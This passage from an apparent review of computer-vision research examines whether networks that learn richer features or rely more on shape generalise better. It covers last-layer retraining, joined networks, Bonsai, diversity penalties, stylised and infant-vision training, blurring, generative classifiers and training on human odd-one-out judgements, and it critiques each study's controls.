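The texture experiments show more clearly the limits of retraining only the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with a shape bias of 21.4%, and retrained its last layer on the stylised version of ImageNet that Geirhos and colleagues had made. The shape bias rose to 34.0%, far below the 81.4% reached by training the whole network on those images. They then retrained on a mixture of ordinary and stylised images and tested on photographs damaged by noise, blur and similar distortions. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy from 39.8% to 40.7%, while training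 the whole network raised it to 45.7%, so most of the gain required changes to the representation.

Theory doesn't settle how much of the useful cue a network learns. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) analyses a two-layer convolutional network and concludes that it learns the spurious feature quickly while the useful one stays close to its random starting value. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, also analyse a two-layer network, and find that it learns both. In their simplified data the useful cue is wrong for a fixed share of images, α, and the spurious cue is wrong for a share that differs between two training sources, β₁ and β₂. They prove that if

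α > (β₁ + β₂)/2

the weight on the spurious cue grows more at every step, but the weight on the useful cue grows as well. With α = 0.25, β₁ = 0.1 and β₂ = 0.2, which are the proportions in the coloured-digit task, the condition holds because 0.25 is greater than 0.15. This would explain how a network can give wrong answers and still have the right feature. The theorem assumes that the units have no nonlinear step, which makes it a weak guide to deep networks.

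### Joining networks that differ only by chance

If one training run leaves out useful features, another run might pick up different ones. Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, give a definition that makes this testable. For a representation Φ, let C(Φ) be the lowest average loss that any last layer can achieve on it. Then Φ₁ contains information that Φ₂ lacks if

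C(Φ₁ and Φ₂ together) < C(Φ₂)

Whether joining two networks' representations helps depends on the images. Suppose one network detects grass and the other detects horns, and every training image of a cow contains both. Joining the representations gains nothing on images like these, but it helps on images of cows on beaches, where there are horns to detect but no grass.

Zhang and Bottou trained several ResNet-50s on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines such things as the starting weights and the order of the images. They then placed the networks' representations side by side and trained a single last layer on them for each of three datasets: ImageNet, iNaturalist (species of animals and plants) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 categories). The table gives the accuracy of each version as a percentage.

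| | Millions of weights | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 75.6 | 37.9 | 73.2 |
| One ResNet-50, four times as wide | 375 | 78.5 | 38.7 | 74.8 |
| Four networks trained together | 94 | 75.6 | 41.9 | 74.1 |
| Four networks trained separately | 94 | 78.2 | 46.6 | 78.2 |
| Ten networks trained separately | 235 | 78.4 | 49.7 | 79.6 |

Ten separately trained networks joined together did no better on ImageNet than one very wide network, but they did 11 points better on iNaturalist, with fewer weights. The separate runs had therefore learned different features that hardly mattered for ImageNet but did matter elsewhere. Training the networks together lost much of this benefit, apparently because the combined model came to rely almost entirely on one of them. The ImageNet accuracy of networks trained together sometimes differed by as much as 73 points.

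Two smaller experiments suggest that networks lose some features during training, in addition to never learning others. In one, Zhang and Bottou trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and then fitted a new last layer for CIFAR-100. Weight decay, a standard penalty that keeps weights small, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9% but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 49.7% to 29.2%. In the other, they saved five copies of one network at intervals during training and joined them. On new categories with one or five examples each, the combined network did about as well as five separately trained networks and much better than the best single copy.

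Fine-tuning the joined networks together on the new task also worked poorly, so Zhang and Bottou had to fine-tune each one separately, freeze it, and then train the shared last layer.

This is strong evidence that ordinary training produces a narrower representation than the images could support. But the new last layers were trained on labelled images from the new task, so the experiments don't show that a joined network works on unfamiliar images without that training.

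### Training on what earlier networks got wrong

Chance is an inefficient way to find new features, so Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, force each new network to look for something the earlier ones missed. They call the algorithm Bonsai, after the trees that gardeners keep small by constant trimming. It works as follows:

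1. Train a network on all the training images, and stop before it starts to memorise them.
2. Split the training images into those it classified correctly and those it got wrong.
3. Train a fresh network to keep its loss low on both sets, always working on whichever set currently has the higher loss.
4. Split the images again according to the new network's mistakes, add the two new sets to the earlier ones, and repeat for the chosen number of rounds.
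5. Train one final network whose single representation feeds several last layers, each of which learns to imitate one of the earlier networks.
6. Freeze that representation and train an ordinary last layer on the true labels.

If the first network used colour, the images it got wrong are the ones whose colour misleads. A second network that used colour would do very badly on them, so it has to use another cue.

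Zhang and colleagues tried six methods designed for distribution shift on the coloured digits, where shape predicts the label for 75% of the images and the link between colour and label reverses in the test. Most of these methods look for a rule that works equally well in both groups of training images. They scored between 43.9% and 54.0% when trained from random starting weights, and between 68.4% and 70.4% on top of the frozen Bonsai representation, close to the 72.1% of a network trained on digits without colour. However, Zhang and colleagues chose the settings using the test images. When they gave the six methods a period of ordinary training first, and chose its length using the test images too, three of the methods came within a point of their Bonsai scores.

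Ordinary training on the frozen Bonsai representation scored only 35.6%. The representation encoded shape, but colour was still the better predictor in the pooled training images, so the extra features did not help without something in training to favour them.

Some other methods choose between cues by assuming that the second-easiest one is right. Zhang and colleagues tested one such method, and it scored 70.9% on the coloured digits. They then changed the noise so that shape became the more predictive cue, which ought to make the task easier, but the method's accuracy fell to 51.0%. The assumption had held only because the designers of the original benchmark made the easiest cue spurious.

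The Camelyon17 results are more convincing because the researchers could choose every setting using only the training hospitals. With settings chosen this way, ordinary training scored 66.6% at the unfamiliar hospital, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points over five runs. A last layer trained on the frozen Bonsai representation scored 78.2%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. A third round of searching for features lowered the average to 72.9%, because it found weaker features and the final network had to fit them into a representation of the same size.

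Zhang and Bottou later tried the simpler approach on the same task. They joined 20 networks that differed only in their random seeds, and the combined network scored 76.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.5. They then compressed the 20 into one network of the usual size, which scored 73.2%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary training doesn't learn rich enough features for Camelyon17. They may be right, but their experiment doesn't prove it. They fitted every last layer on the three training hospitals, so ordinary training may have learned the right features and the last layer may have weighted them wrongly, as happened on Waterbirds. Fitting a last layer on labelled images from the test hospital would show which explanation is right.

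Feature-augmented training, proposed by Chen and colleagues, uses the same idea but keeps a single network. In each round they split the training images by whether the current network classifies them correctly. They then train it to reduce the highest loss among the sets it got wrong, so that it learns new features, while keeping the loss low on the sets it got right, so that it doesn't lose the old ones. Training stops when no new predictive feature appears. They report that this improved several methods for distribution shift on coloured digits and six real-world collections. Their theory suggests why this helps. IRMv1, one of the best known of these methods, looks for a representation on which the same last layer is best for every training source. In their analysis, it can't learn new features and can only use those that ordinary training has already found.

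### Training models to differ

Another approach trains many models at once and penalises them for being alike. Teney and colleagues measure the similarity of two models by their gradients. A gradient lists how much a model's top score would change if each of its input numbers changed slightly. Two models that both rely on the digit in a collage have gradients that point the same way, so multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a large number. The training objective is

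sum of the models' ordinary losses + λ × sum of gradient similarities over all pairs of models

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. To save computation, the models share their early layers.

Teney and colleagues tested this on their four-picture collages. Without the penalty, 32 models with different random seeds all used the digit. Among 96 models trained with the penalty, the best for each picture scored 95.8% on digits, 84.7% on house numbers, 71.7% on clothing and 61.7% on photographs. Models trained with only one informative picture scored 99.7%, 89.7%, 77.4% and 68.7% respectively. The penalty succeeded in finding neglected cues, but each model tended to specialise in one picture, so none learned all four.

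Using different seeds helped in Zhang and Bottou's work but not with the collages, probably because the collages have a stronger easiest cue. One digit in each collage is enough to get every training label right, whereas ImageNet has no single cue that simple and reliable.

On ordinary photographs the gains are much smaller. In one dataset, the training photographs show people doing six activities in typical places, such as climbing on rock, and the test photographs show them in untypical places, such as climbing on ice. The best of 64 models scored 67.1% with the penalty and 64.9% without. Two simpler penalties on individual models reached 67.0%. Teney and colleagues also used test accuracy to pick the best model, which inflates the result for any large set of models. Even without the penalty, the best of the 64 scored 2.9 points above their average.

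To check whether the gain was just an accident of selection, they trained models on cartoons, photographs and sketches, chose the one that did best on paintings, and tested it on a different task, detecting horses and people in another set of photographs. Its AUC was 0.797, against 0.746 for the model chosen in the same way from a collection trained without the penalty, so at least some of the gain was not due to selection.

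### Disagreement on unlabelled images

Researchers can compare answers instead of gradients. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) introduced DivDis, which first trains several last layers that all fit the labelled images but give different answers on unlabelled images from the target setting. It then uses a few labels from that setting to choose one of these layers. D-BAT, a method by Pagliardini and colleagues, trains separate models one after another and pushes each to disagree with the previous ones.

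Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, show that these methods depend heavily on which unlabelled images they are given. Suppose the first model classifies birds by background, and there are 100 unlabelled photographs. If the backgrounds are random, a model that classifies the birds correctly will agree with the first on about 50 photographs. DivDis trains models to give statistically independent answers, so the correct model meets its criterion. D-BAT trains models to disagree on all 100, so it penalises the correct model. If every bird is against the wrong background, the correct model disagrees with the first on all 100, which meets D-BAT's criterion but not DivDis's.

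Benoit and colleagues confirmed this on images that pair a digit with a photograph. Each method did best with its preferred mixture, and accuracy fell by up to 30 points with other mixtures. If the spurious cue also predicts the correct label in every unlabelled image, neither method can do better than guessing.

Training models to disagree on unlabelled images isn't enough by itself to find one that labels them correctly. With two categories, 100 unlabelled images can be labelled in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, and a flexible enough network could fit the training images along with any of these labellings. Benoit and colleagues prove that nearly twice as many models as there are unlabelled images can disagree widely with each other without any of them doing better than guessing. In practice the methods work because the network's design and earlier training favour sensible answers.

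Their experiments support this. On a version of Waterbirds with no mismatched training images and on a collection of household objects, the best pretrained network beat the next best by between 10 and 20 points, and no network was best on both. Training more models didn't close the gap. With D-BAT and the second-best network on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 57.1% whether the researchers trained two, three, four or five models.

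Which network does better can also depend on the unlabelled images. Benoit and colleagues kept the training images fixed and built two unlabelled sets from CIFAR-10. On one, a simple fully connected network reached 89.2% and a ResNet-18 reached 56.7%. On the other, the simple network reached 55.4% and the ResNet-18 reached 77.0%. They designed the sets to produce this reversal, so the result shows that it can happen but not how often.

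### Larger pretrained networks

All these results come from 2021 to 2023, and their standard network, the ResNet-50, is small by current standards. Some of the experiments used larger networks, which did better with last-layer retraining. Izmailov and colleagues compared 78 networks on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, and those with higher ordinary accuracy on a benchmark also had higher worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining. The best scores, 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA, both came from ordinary training of a strong pretrained network followed by a new last layer.

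A high ImageNet score predicts good performance less reliably for the disagreement methods. In Benoit and colleagues' comparison, the network with the best ImageNet score, a vision transformer, did much worse than others with both DivDis and D-BAT.

Joining networks still helped at a larger scale. Zhang and Bottou took four networks that others had trained on a billion unlabelled Instagram images, joined them, and adjusted them for ImageNet. The four had 2.3 billion weights in total and reached 85.5% accuracy. A single network from the same family with 10 billion weights reached 85.8%.

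Among the 2026 studies, Oh and colleagues' work on infrared tumour images gives Bonsai some indirect support, because the best general remedy they tested also trained a second network with extra weight on the first one's mistakes. Pedersen and colleagues tested MedCLIP with new last layers on a frozen representation, but the drain labels were unreliable, so the result is hard to interpret.

### How much each method was told

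The methods used very different amounts of help beyond ordinary labelled training images, so their scores can't be ranked together. The table shows what extra help each one used.

| Method | Extra information |
|---|---|
| Group DRO | The group of every training image |
| Last-layer retraining | Held-out labelled images, with the group of each |
| Joined networks on new tasks | Labelled images of the new task |
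| Bonsai on coloured digits | For most of the six methods, which group each training image came from; for all, settings chosen on the test images |
| Bonsai or joined networks on Camelyon17 | None from the new hospital, when researchers chose the settings on the training hospitals |
| Teney and colleagues' diverse models | None in training; best model chosen on the test images |
| DivDis and D-BAT | Unlabelled images in which the spurious cue often fails, and some way to choose between the models |

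Some methods get even more help than this. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that nearly all methods for handling spurious cues, including those that claim not to need group labels, use them to choose their settings. Benoit and colleagues assumed that the best finished model would always be chosen, so the accuracies they report for DivDis and D-BAT are upper limits.

### When extra features help

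To measure what the features themselves contribute, researchers have to keep the information fixed and change only the representation. Izmailov and colleagues did this on Waterbirds and similar benchmarks. Features from special training methods performed almost the same as features from ordinary training, because the ordinary features already contained what the last layer needed. Pretraining on large image collections, however, made a big difference.

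Zhang and Bottou also kept the information fixed, and richer representations raised accuracy on iNaturalist from 37.9% to 49.7%. Telling the species in iNaturalist apart requires distinctions that were of little use in training on ImageNet. Extra features therefore seem to help most when the new task needs cues that the old one did not, or when one training cue is so simple and reliable that the network never learns the others, as in the collages.

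The Camelyon17 experiments are the most direct support for premise 4, that networks which learn more cues fail less. Accuracy rose by about 10 points with the same training images and no labels from the new hospital. The reason is less certain. A network whose last layer spreads its weight over many features may simply lose less accuracy when one of them stops working, which would also explain why the results varied so much less between runs. The experiments also show an improvement only under distribution shift. Teney and colleagues cite work in which a similar diversity penalty made a group of networks harder to fool with deliberate changes, but they did not test this, and none of the other experiments involved an attacker.

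## Experiments that change the training images or the training task

Last-layer retraining, Bonsai and the joined networks leave the photographs and their labels unchanged. Other researchers alter the photographs or give the network a different task, so that the usual shortcuts stop working. Many report that the network then uses shape more and classifies damaged images more accurately. To test whether using shape more caused the improvement, researchers have to change which cue the network uses while keeping the rest of the training the same, or change the rest of the training while keeping the cue the same.

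### Repainted photographs

Stylised training, which Geirhos and colleagues presented in 2019, repaints each photograph in the style of a random painting. One cat may have the brushwork of a seascape and the next that of a portrait, so texture no longer predicts "cat", but the outline still does.

Training on repainted images alone lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore trained a network on both kinds, then on ordinary photographs alone. It was slightly more accurate on ImageNet than a standard network, better at locating objects in other image collections, and more resistant to most distortions. They credited these gains to shape in their title, which ends "increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness".

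Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues tested that explanation in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021). They trained small networks (ResNet-18s) on 20 ImageNet categories and varied the ingredients of the stylised images. Some networks trained on edge maps, which are black-and-white line drawings that another network traced from the photographs, keeping the outlines but not the texture. Others trained on stylised edge maps, which are the same drawings with a painting's style applied, or on a blend that averages a stylised edge map with the original photograph.

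Every network except the ordinary one then trained further on a mixture that included ordinary photographs, and all of them reached about 87% on ordinary test images. The researchers tested them on 15 kinds of simulated damage, such as noise, blur and frost, at five strengths. They also counted how each network classified 100 cue-conflict pictures. The shape bias in the table is calculated from those counts with the usual formula.

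| Training images | Shape decisions | Texture decisions | Shape bias | Accuracy on damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Blend | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

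The network trained on edge maps chose the shape four times as often as the ordinary one, but did slightly worse on damaged images. The network trained on the blend was the most accurate on damaged images, yet it chose the shape least often of the specially trained networks. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes the network robust and that the higher shape bias is a by-product. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings.

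Their ranking depends on how they measure shape bias. The network trained on edge maps made more shape decisions than the one trained on stylised photographs, but the stylised network ranked first by the usual formula because it almost never chose the texture. The conclusion holds under both measures, since the blend ranked near the bottom for shape and first for accuracy. However, in the later training, mistakes on edge maps counted for only a hundredth as much as mistakes on photographs, which may have undone some of what the network learned from edge maps. The experiment is therefore good evidence that more shape decisions are not enough to make a network robust, but weaker evidence that shape contributes nothing to the success of stylised training.

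Mummadi and colleagues also found that an ordinary network needs surprisingly little adjustment. They changed only the numbers in its normalisation layers, which multiply each feature by one learned number and add another. They froze everything else and trained on one kind of damaged image at a time. Accuracy on blurred images rose from 43.0% to 77.3%, and on frosted ones from 66.6% to 81.0%. Adjusting the same numbers on stylised images raised the number of decisions based on shape from 63 to 130 out of 400. This does not solve the problem of unforeseen damage, because the network trained on the damage it would be tested on. But it suggests that the ordinary network already encodes many of the features it needs and gives them too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues gained much less by retraining only the last layer on stylised images, perhaps because the useful features are already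 too weak by the time they reach it.

Relying more on shape can also lower accuracy on some tasks. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared an ordinary ResNeXt-50 with a version whose filters read pixels spaced further apart, which makes it favour shape. They froze both networks and trained a new last layer on each. The shape-favouring network did better on sketches (57.6% against 54.5%) and silhouettes (95.0% against 92.9%). On dog breeds it scored 45.0%, against 71.5% for the ordinary one, presumably because many breeds differ mainly in their coats. The shape-favouring network had replaced one cue with another, so its representation was not richer in the sense of encoding more cues.

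### Images that imitate infant vision

Newborns see a blurred, faint and almost colourless world, while networks normally train on sharp photographs from the start. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) collected measurements of human eyesight from birth to 25 years and fitted smooth curves to them. They then used a three-part pipeline to degrade each training image to match the network's simulated age.

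The first is blur. Its spread in pixels is

σ = 4 × (20/600) × w / (100 × x)

where w is the width of the image and x is the acuity. An acuity of 20/600 means seeing from 20 feet what an adult with normal sight sees from 600. For an image 224 pixels wide, the formula gives a spread of about 9 pixels at 20/600, 3 pixels at 20/200 and 0.3 pixels at 20/20.

The second is colour. The pipeline mixes the colour image with a grey copy:

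image = (1 − S) × grey + S × colour

where S rises from 0 in a newborn to 1 in an adult.

The third is contrast, the difference in strength between light and dark. A mathematical step called the Fourier transform splits the image into wave patterns, from coarse to fine, each with its own power. The pipeline deletes every pattern whose power is below

T = P × β × (1 − C) / max(⌊t/λ⌋, 1)

where P is the power of the strongest pattern, C is the contrast sensitivity at age t (between 0 and 1), t is in months, and β and λ are settings. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. If β is 0.0001 and C is 0, the image loses every pattern with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power. As C approaches 1 the threshold falls to zero and nothing disappears. The division makes it fall faster, so that with λ at 100 the threshold halves at 200 months.

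Lu and colleagues also had to decide how many months the network ages with each pass through the training images. At one, two or four months per pass, reaching 25 years takes 300, 150 or 75 passes. Among the three versions they picked, networks that aged more slowly relied more on shape.

On ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. The fastest-ageing version reached 70% shape bias and 65.0% accuracy. The middle version reached 83% shape bias but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and the slowest reached 90% shape bias, close to the adult figure of about 96%.

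Since cue-conflict scores can mislead, the researchers also used pictures in which a scene, such as a market or a forest, is arranged in the shape of a teapot or a guitar. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7% of the pictures, and one trained on stylised images did so in 14.3%. The slowest-ageing version, trained on ImageNet, did so in 36.2%. This is better evidence than the cue-conflict score that the network's use of shape really changed, though it still missed nearly two thirds of the shapes.

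The networks were also more accurate on degraded images. Lu and colleagues tested the middle version on 16 kinds of degradation, each at five strengths. At the higher strengths it was about twice as accurate as the ordinary network on noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on faults such as heavy compression and missing pixels.

The researchers trained networks with every combination of blur, colour and contrast to see which mattered. Shape bias was 34% with ordinary training, 41% with blur alone, 44% with blur and colour, 73% with contrast alone and 85% with all three. Contrast also protected the networks most against damage and attack, while blur and colour helped mainly against certain blurs and compression. In another control, the researchers kept the same degraded images but shuffled the ages, which lowered shape bias, especially later in training.

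These causal experiments on the training images show that deleting weak patterns makes a network both more reliant on shape and more resistant to damage, but they don't show that the reliance on shape produces the resistance. A network that spends its early training without weak patterns may learn to rely less on them, including the ones that noise adds, regardless of how much it relies on shape.

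The attack results should be read with more caution. One attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's loss, while keeping the change to each pixel within a limit, ε. At the strongest setting, the middle version classified 39% of images correctly and the ordinary network 11%. Against a simpler, single-step attack, the figures were 40% and 17%. But ε was only 0.001 on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1. That is about a quarter of one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, so saving the attacked image in that format would round the change away. Lu and colleagues trained some of their comparison networks with a limit of 4/255, which is about 16 times as large. The attacks they call "black-box" added random noise and did not search for the most damaging change.

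So the infant pipeline protects against extremely weak attacks, but it is still unknown whether it protects against changes of two or three brightness steps, which an attacker could easily make. Adversarially trained networks, tested for comparison, did well against the single-step attacks, but the middle version of the pipeline was about twice as accurate under strong impulse noise and took less than a quarter of the computation to train.

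### Blurring the test images instead

Several groups had earlier trained networks on blurred images, usually moving from blurred to sharp in a few stages. The networks became more robust, but their shape bias stayed well below that of humans. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) instead blurred the test images shown to already trained networks, without any further training.

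Their main network was OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large CLIP-type network. They tested it on a benchmark of 17 sets of unusual pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise, for which human answers already existed. The table includes Imagen, an image generator that Jaini and colleagues had turned into a classifier. Error consistency is 0 when two observers make the same mistakes no more often than chance, and 1 when their mistakes always coincide. The figure for people is the average agreement between pairs of people.

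| | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 0.43 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, original images | 60% | 0.28 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 and enlarged again | 91% | 0.35 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 96% | 0.37 | 72% |
| Imagen | 99% | 0.31 | 71% |

Blurring raised shape bias to the human level simply by removing information, but accuracy on the unusual pictures fell. Few other experiments remove a cue without changing anything about the training.

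Wolff and colleagues have a good explanation for why the blurred network resembles people more. The people in the benchmark saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, too briefly for the eye to pick up much fine detail, so they were in effect looking at poorer pictures than the networks. The blur that made the network most like people is close to the one that best fits measurements of human sensitivity at that duration. The best filter found by an algorithm also kept mostly the coarse patterns, although the researchers fitted and tested it on the same images.

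Training with noise has a similar effect on shape bias. According to Wolff and colleagues, Jaini and colleagues retrained a standard ResNet-50 on images with the kind of noise used to train image generators, and its shape bias rose to 78%. A standard ResNet-101 reached 80% without retraining when the test images were blurred.

### Modelling the whole image

An ordinary classifier learns which label goes with an image. A generative classifier learns what the images of each category look like, and picks the category under which the image in front of it is most probable:

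answer = the category y with the largest p(image | y) × p(y)

Researchers can use an image generator to classify a photograph by adding noise to it and having the generator remove the noise, once with a caption for "cat", once with one for "dog", and so on. They then choose the label whose caption led to the best restoration.

The cow example shows the appeal of a generative classifier. The green of the ground had a typical value of 1 and the horns 0.1, and ordinary training gave the horns a hundredth of the green's influence. Suppose that within each category the two cues vary independently, each in a bell curve with a standard deviation of half its typical value. A generative classifier then adds up 2 × mean × value / variance for each cue. At their typical values, the green contributes 2 × 1 × 1 / 0.25 = 8, and the horns contribute 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.0025 = 8. The green no longer reduces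 the horns' influence, because the classifier has to model the horns even when the green is enough to identify the category.

For a cow in the desert, the two cues still cancel (−8 + 8 = 0), so the output favours neither class. The model's weights are also in the ratio 1 to 10, which made the model in the earlier example much easier to attack.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) provides evidence from real networks, using image generators to classify pictures and language models to classify text. It reports that these generative classifiers do better than ordinary ones under realistic distribution shifts, without anyone having to identify the spurious cue first. That would be an advantage over group DRO and last-layer retraining, which require the groups to be known. The proposed explanation is the same as in the cow example, that the training objective forces the network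 to model the whole input. But a generator and a classifier usually differ in much more than their objective, so the comparison alone can't show that using more cues caused the gain.

Such differences can easily mislead, as the case of Imagen shows. Jaini and colleagues found that Imagen had a shape bias of 99% and made the most human-like errors of any network at the time, and they suspected that its generative objective or the noise in its training was responsible. But Imagen shrinks every image to 64 by 64 pixels before processing it. When Wolff and colleagues did the same to OpenCLIP's images, its shape bias rose to 91% and its errors became more human-like than Imagen's. The shrinking is therefore enough to explain most of Imagen's resemblance to humans. This doesn't count against the separate claim of better accuracy under distribution shift.

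A fair test of the objective needs one network design and one set of images. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, provided this with a network whose scores serve two purposes at once. Converted into probabilities in the usual way, they classify the image. Added together (after exponentiating each one), they measure how probable the image is. The training objective mixes the two:

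objective = α × (modelling the images) + (1 − α) × (predicting the labels)

with a correction that keeps both parts on a similar scale. The researchers trained 11 networks with α from 0 to 1 and compared them with people on six tests, including judgements of gloss, errors on distorted images, and the regions that people mark as useful for recognising an object.

Networks always matched people best at an intermediate α, between 0.3 and 0.8. Shape bias rose steadily with α, to almost 70% in the best mixed networks. Since only the objective changed, this is good evidence that modelling images makes a network use shape more. But error consistency peaked at about the middle while shape bias kept rising, so greater use of shape can't be the only thing that makes a network's errors human-like.

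Chang Ortega and colleagues present the middle point as a discovery about human vision, but I'm less sure the result at the generative end deserves that much weight. At α = 1 the network never sees a label, so it could hardly do well at recognising objects. It also differs from a generative classifier, which learns what each category looks like. The finding that a little image modelling beats none is more informative. The mixed networks still matched human errors less well than Imagen, which had far more training data.

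### Labels that say more

An ordinary label gives only a picture's category, with cats as different from dogs as from lorries. In 2021 Boyuan Chen and colleagues replaced these labels with recordings of the category names, training the network to output an image of the spoken word's sound. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed about the same, but the networks resisted attacks better and learned more from small datasets. Scrambled recordings with no recognisable words also helped. The researchers credited the size and irregularity of the target, and its meaning seems to have mattered little.

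*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (Gowda, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses written descriptions of each category and a frozen language model. One method penalises the image network when its representations of any two images in a batch are more or less alike than the descriptions of their categories. The descriptions of cats and dogs have more in common than those of cats and lorries, so the network learns to place cats nearer to dogs than to lorries. This makes the representation richer in the sense of better organised. The other method passes the image's representation through a frozen block of the language model before the last layer.

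The first method raised accuracy on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, from 58.7% to 65.6%, and on drawings, cartoons and other renditions of objects from 10.6% to 15.0%. For waterbirds on land, the hardest group in Waterbirds, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 18.2%, and to 20.2% with the frozen block. That is still far below the roughly 75% that ordinary networks pretrained on ImageNet reach on the worst group. Both methods made the networks rely less on texture.

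Under PGD attacks on small photographs, the network that learned from descriptions did better than the ordinary one at every attack strength. The network with the frozen block did worse than the ordinary one under weak attacks and better under strong ones. Gowda and colleagues take this as a sign that this network had learned more abstract features. The extra block might also make the attack's gradient harder to follow, and a ten-step attack is too short to rule that out.

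The main comparisons are all against ordinary labels. Given the result with scrambled speech, the obvious control is to assign descriptions to the wrong categories. Without it, the experiments show only that lower reliance on texture accompanies the gains, and even the role of language is uncertain.

### Several views of one scene

Children see the same chair from many angles as they walk round it, while ImageNet mostly contains unrelated photographs. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) studied networks trained without object labels on several photographs of one scene, taken from different places. The networks learn to estimate how far away each point is, where the camera was, and how confident they are in these estimates.

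In the test, two images show one object from different angles and a third shows a different object, and the task is to pick the odd one out. The objects range from chairs to abstract shapes without names. The researchers passed each pair of images through the network, which had not been trained on this task, and recorded its confidence. Confidence should be high when both images show the same object, so the odd one out is the image whose pairings have the lowest confidence.

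On a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect, the network VGGT scored 83.0% and people scored 78.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant. More than 300 people took part. DINOv2, which learned from single images, scored 28.5%. VGGT was the only one of the four multi-view networks to reach the human level, so training on many views doesn't guarantee human-level performance.

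DINOv2 also supplies VGGT's first stage, which Bonnen and colleagues describe as frozen. The later layers can't recover information that the first stage has lost, so DINOv2's output must already contain most of what the task needs. DINOv2 scores low because the test compares images using one overall summary of each. Training on many views seems to have taught VGGT to match parts of two images, which organises the representation better for this task without adding a missing cue.

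VGGT's training only loosely resembles childhood. The network learns from exact depths and from camera positions in a single coordinate system, whereas a child has only two eyes and a sense of its own movement. The gain accompanies better use of 3D shape, but its cause is unclear because the two networks also differ in their training images, their size and how the researchers read out their answers. Finding the cause would require training a network of the same design on single views of the same scenes.

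Pictures that were hard for VGGT were also hard for people. Across 30 groups of trials sorted by the network's confidence, human accuracy rose from 63.0% in the lowest-confidence group to 92.5% in the highest. People also took longer on trials where VGGT's answer stabilised only in its later layers, but this correlation fell to 0.16 after the researchers controlled for the network's confidence.

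## Experiments that train networks on human judgements or brain recordings

Category descriptions contain people's general knowledge about a kind of object. Researchers can also train a network to match people's comparisons of particular pictures, or recordings of cell activity in a monkey's visual cortex. In most of these experiments, they aim to make the network's representation richer by organising its cues as people do, so the network may benefit without encoding anything new.

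A network trained on human judgements or brain recordings also trains on more images, and its target has far more detail than a category label. Researchers therefore have to check that an equally detailed target from another source produces a smaller gain before they credit the gain to human vision.

### What odd-one-out answers measure

Researchers can study how people organise objects by showing them three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. Given a dog, a fish and a lorry, most people would pick the lorry, grouping the dog with the fish. Given a dog, a fish and a wolf, they would pick the fish. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* defines the similarity of two pictures as the probability that people group them together across many different third pictures. The THINGS dataset contains about 4.7 million such answers for photographs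 of 1,854 objects.

A network can take the same test. For each pair of pictures, researchers multiply the two representations entry by entry and add up the products, which gives a similarity s. They then turn the three similarities into probabilities:

p(dog and fish) = e^s(dog, fish) / (e^s(dog, fish) + e^s(dog, lorry) + e^s(fish, lorry))

If the similarities are 2, 0 and 0, this comes to 7.4 / 9.4 = 0.79, so the network leaves out the lorry 79% of the time. Random guessing would match people's answers a third of the time. Because people disagree with one another, no model can be expected to match more than about 67% of their answers on THINGS.

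### Ten million simulated judgements

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, argue that networks capture fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, better than broad ones. In an ordinary vision transformer, lizards were close to some plants and fruits because they share texture, colour or background. Training on the human answers directly would be the obvious correction, but 1,854 photographs are very few for a network with tens of millions of weights. So the researchers built a stand-in for the human participants:

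1. Take a large SigLIP network, which has learned to match images to text, and compute its representation x of each THINGS photograph.
2. Learn a new representation x′ = Wx + b, where W is a grid of weights and b a list of offsets, so that the odd-one-out probabilities match people's. The target includes how divided people were about each set of three. A penalty keeps W close to a plain rescaling, so that close neighbours stay close.
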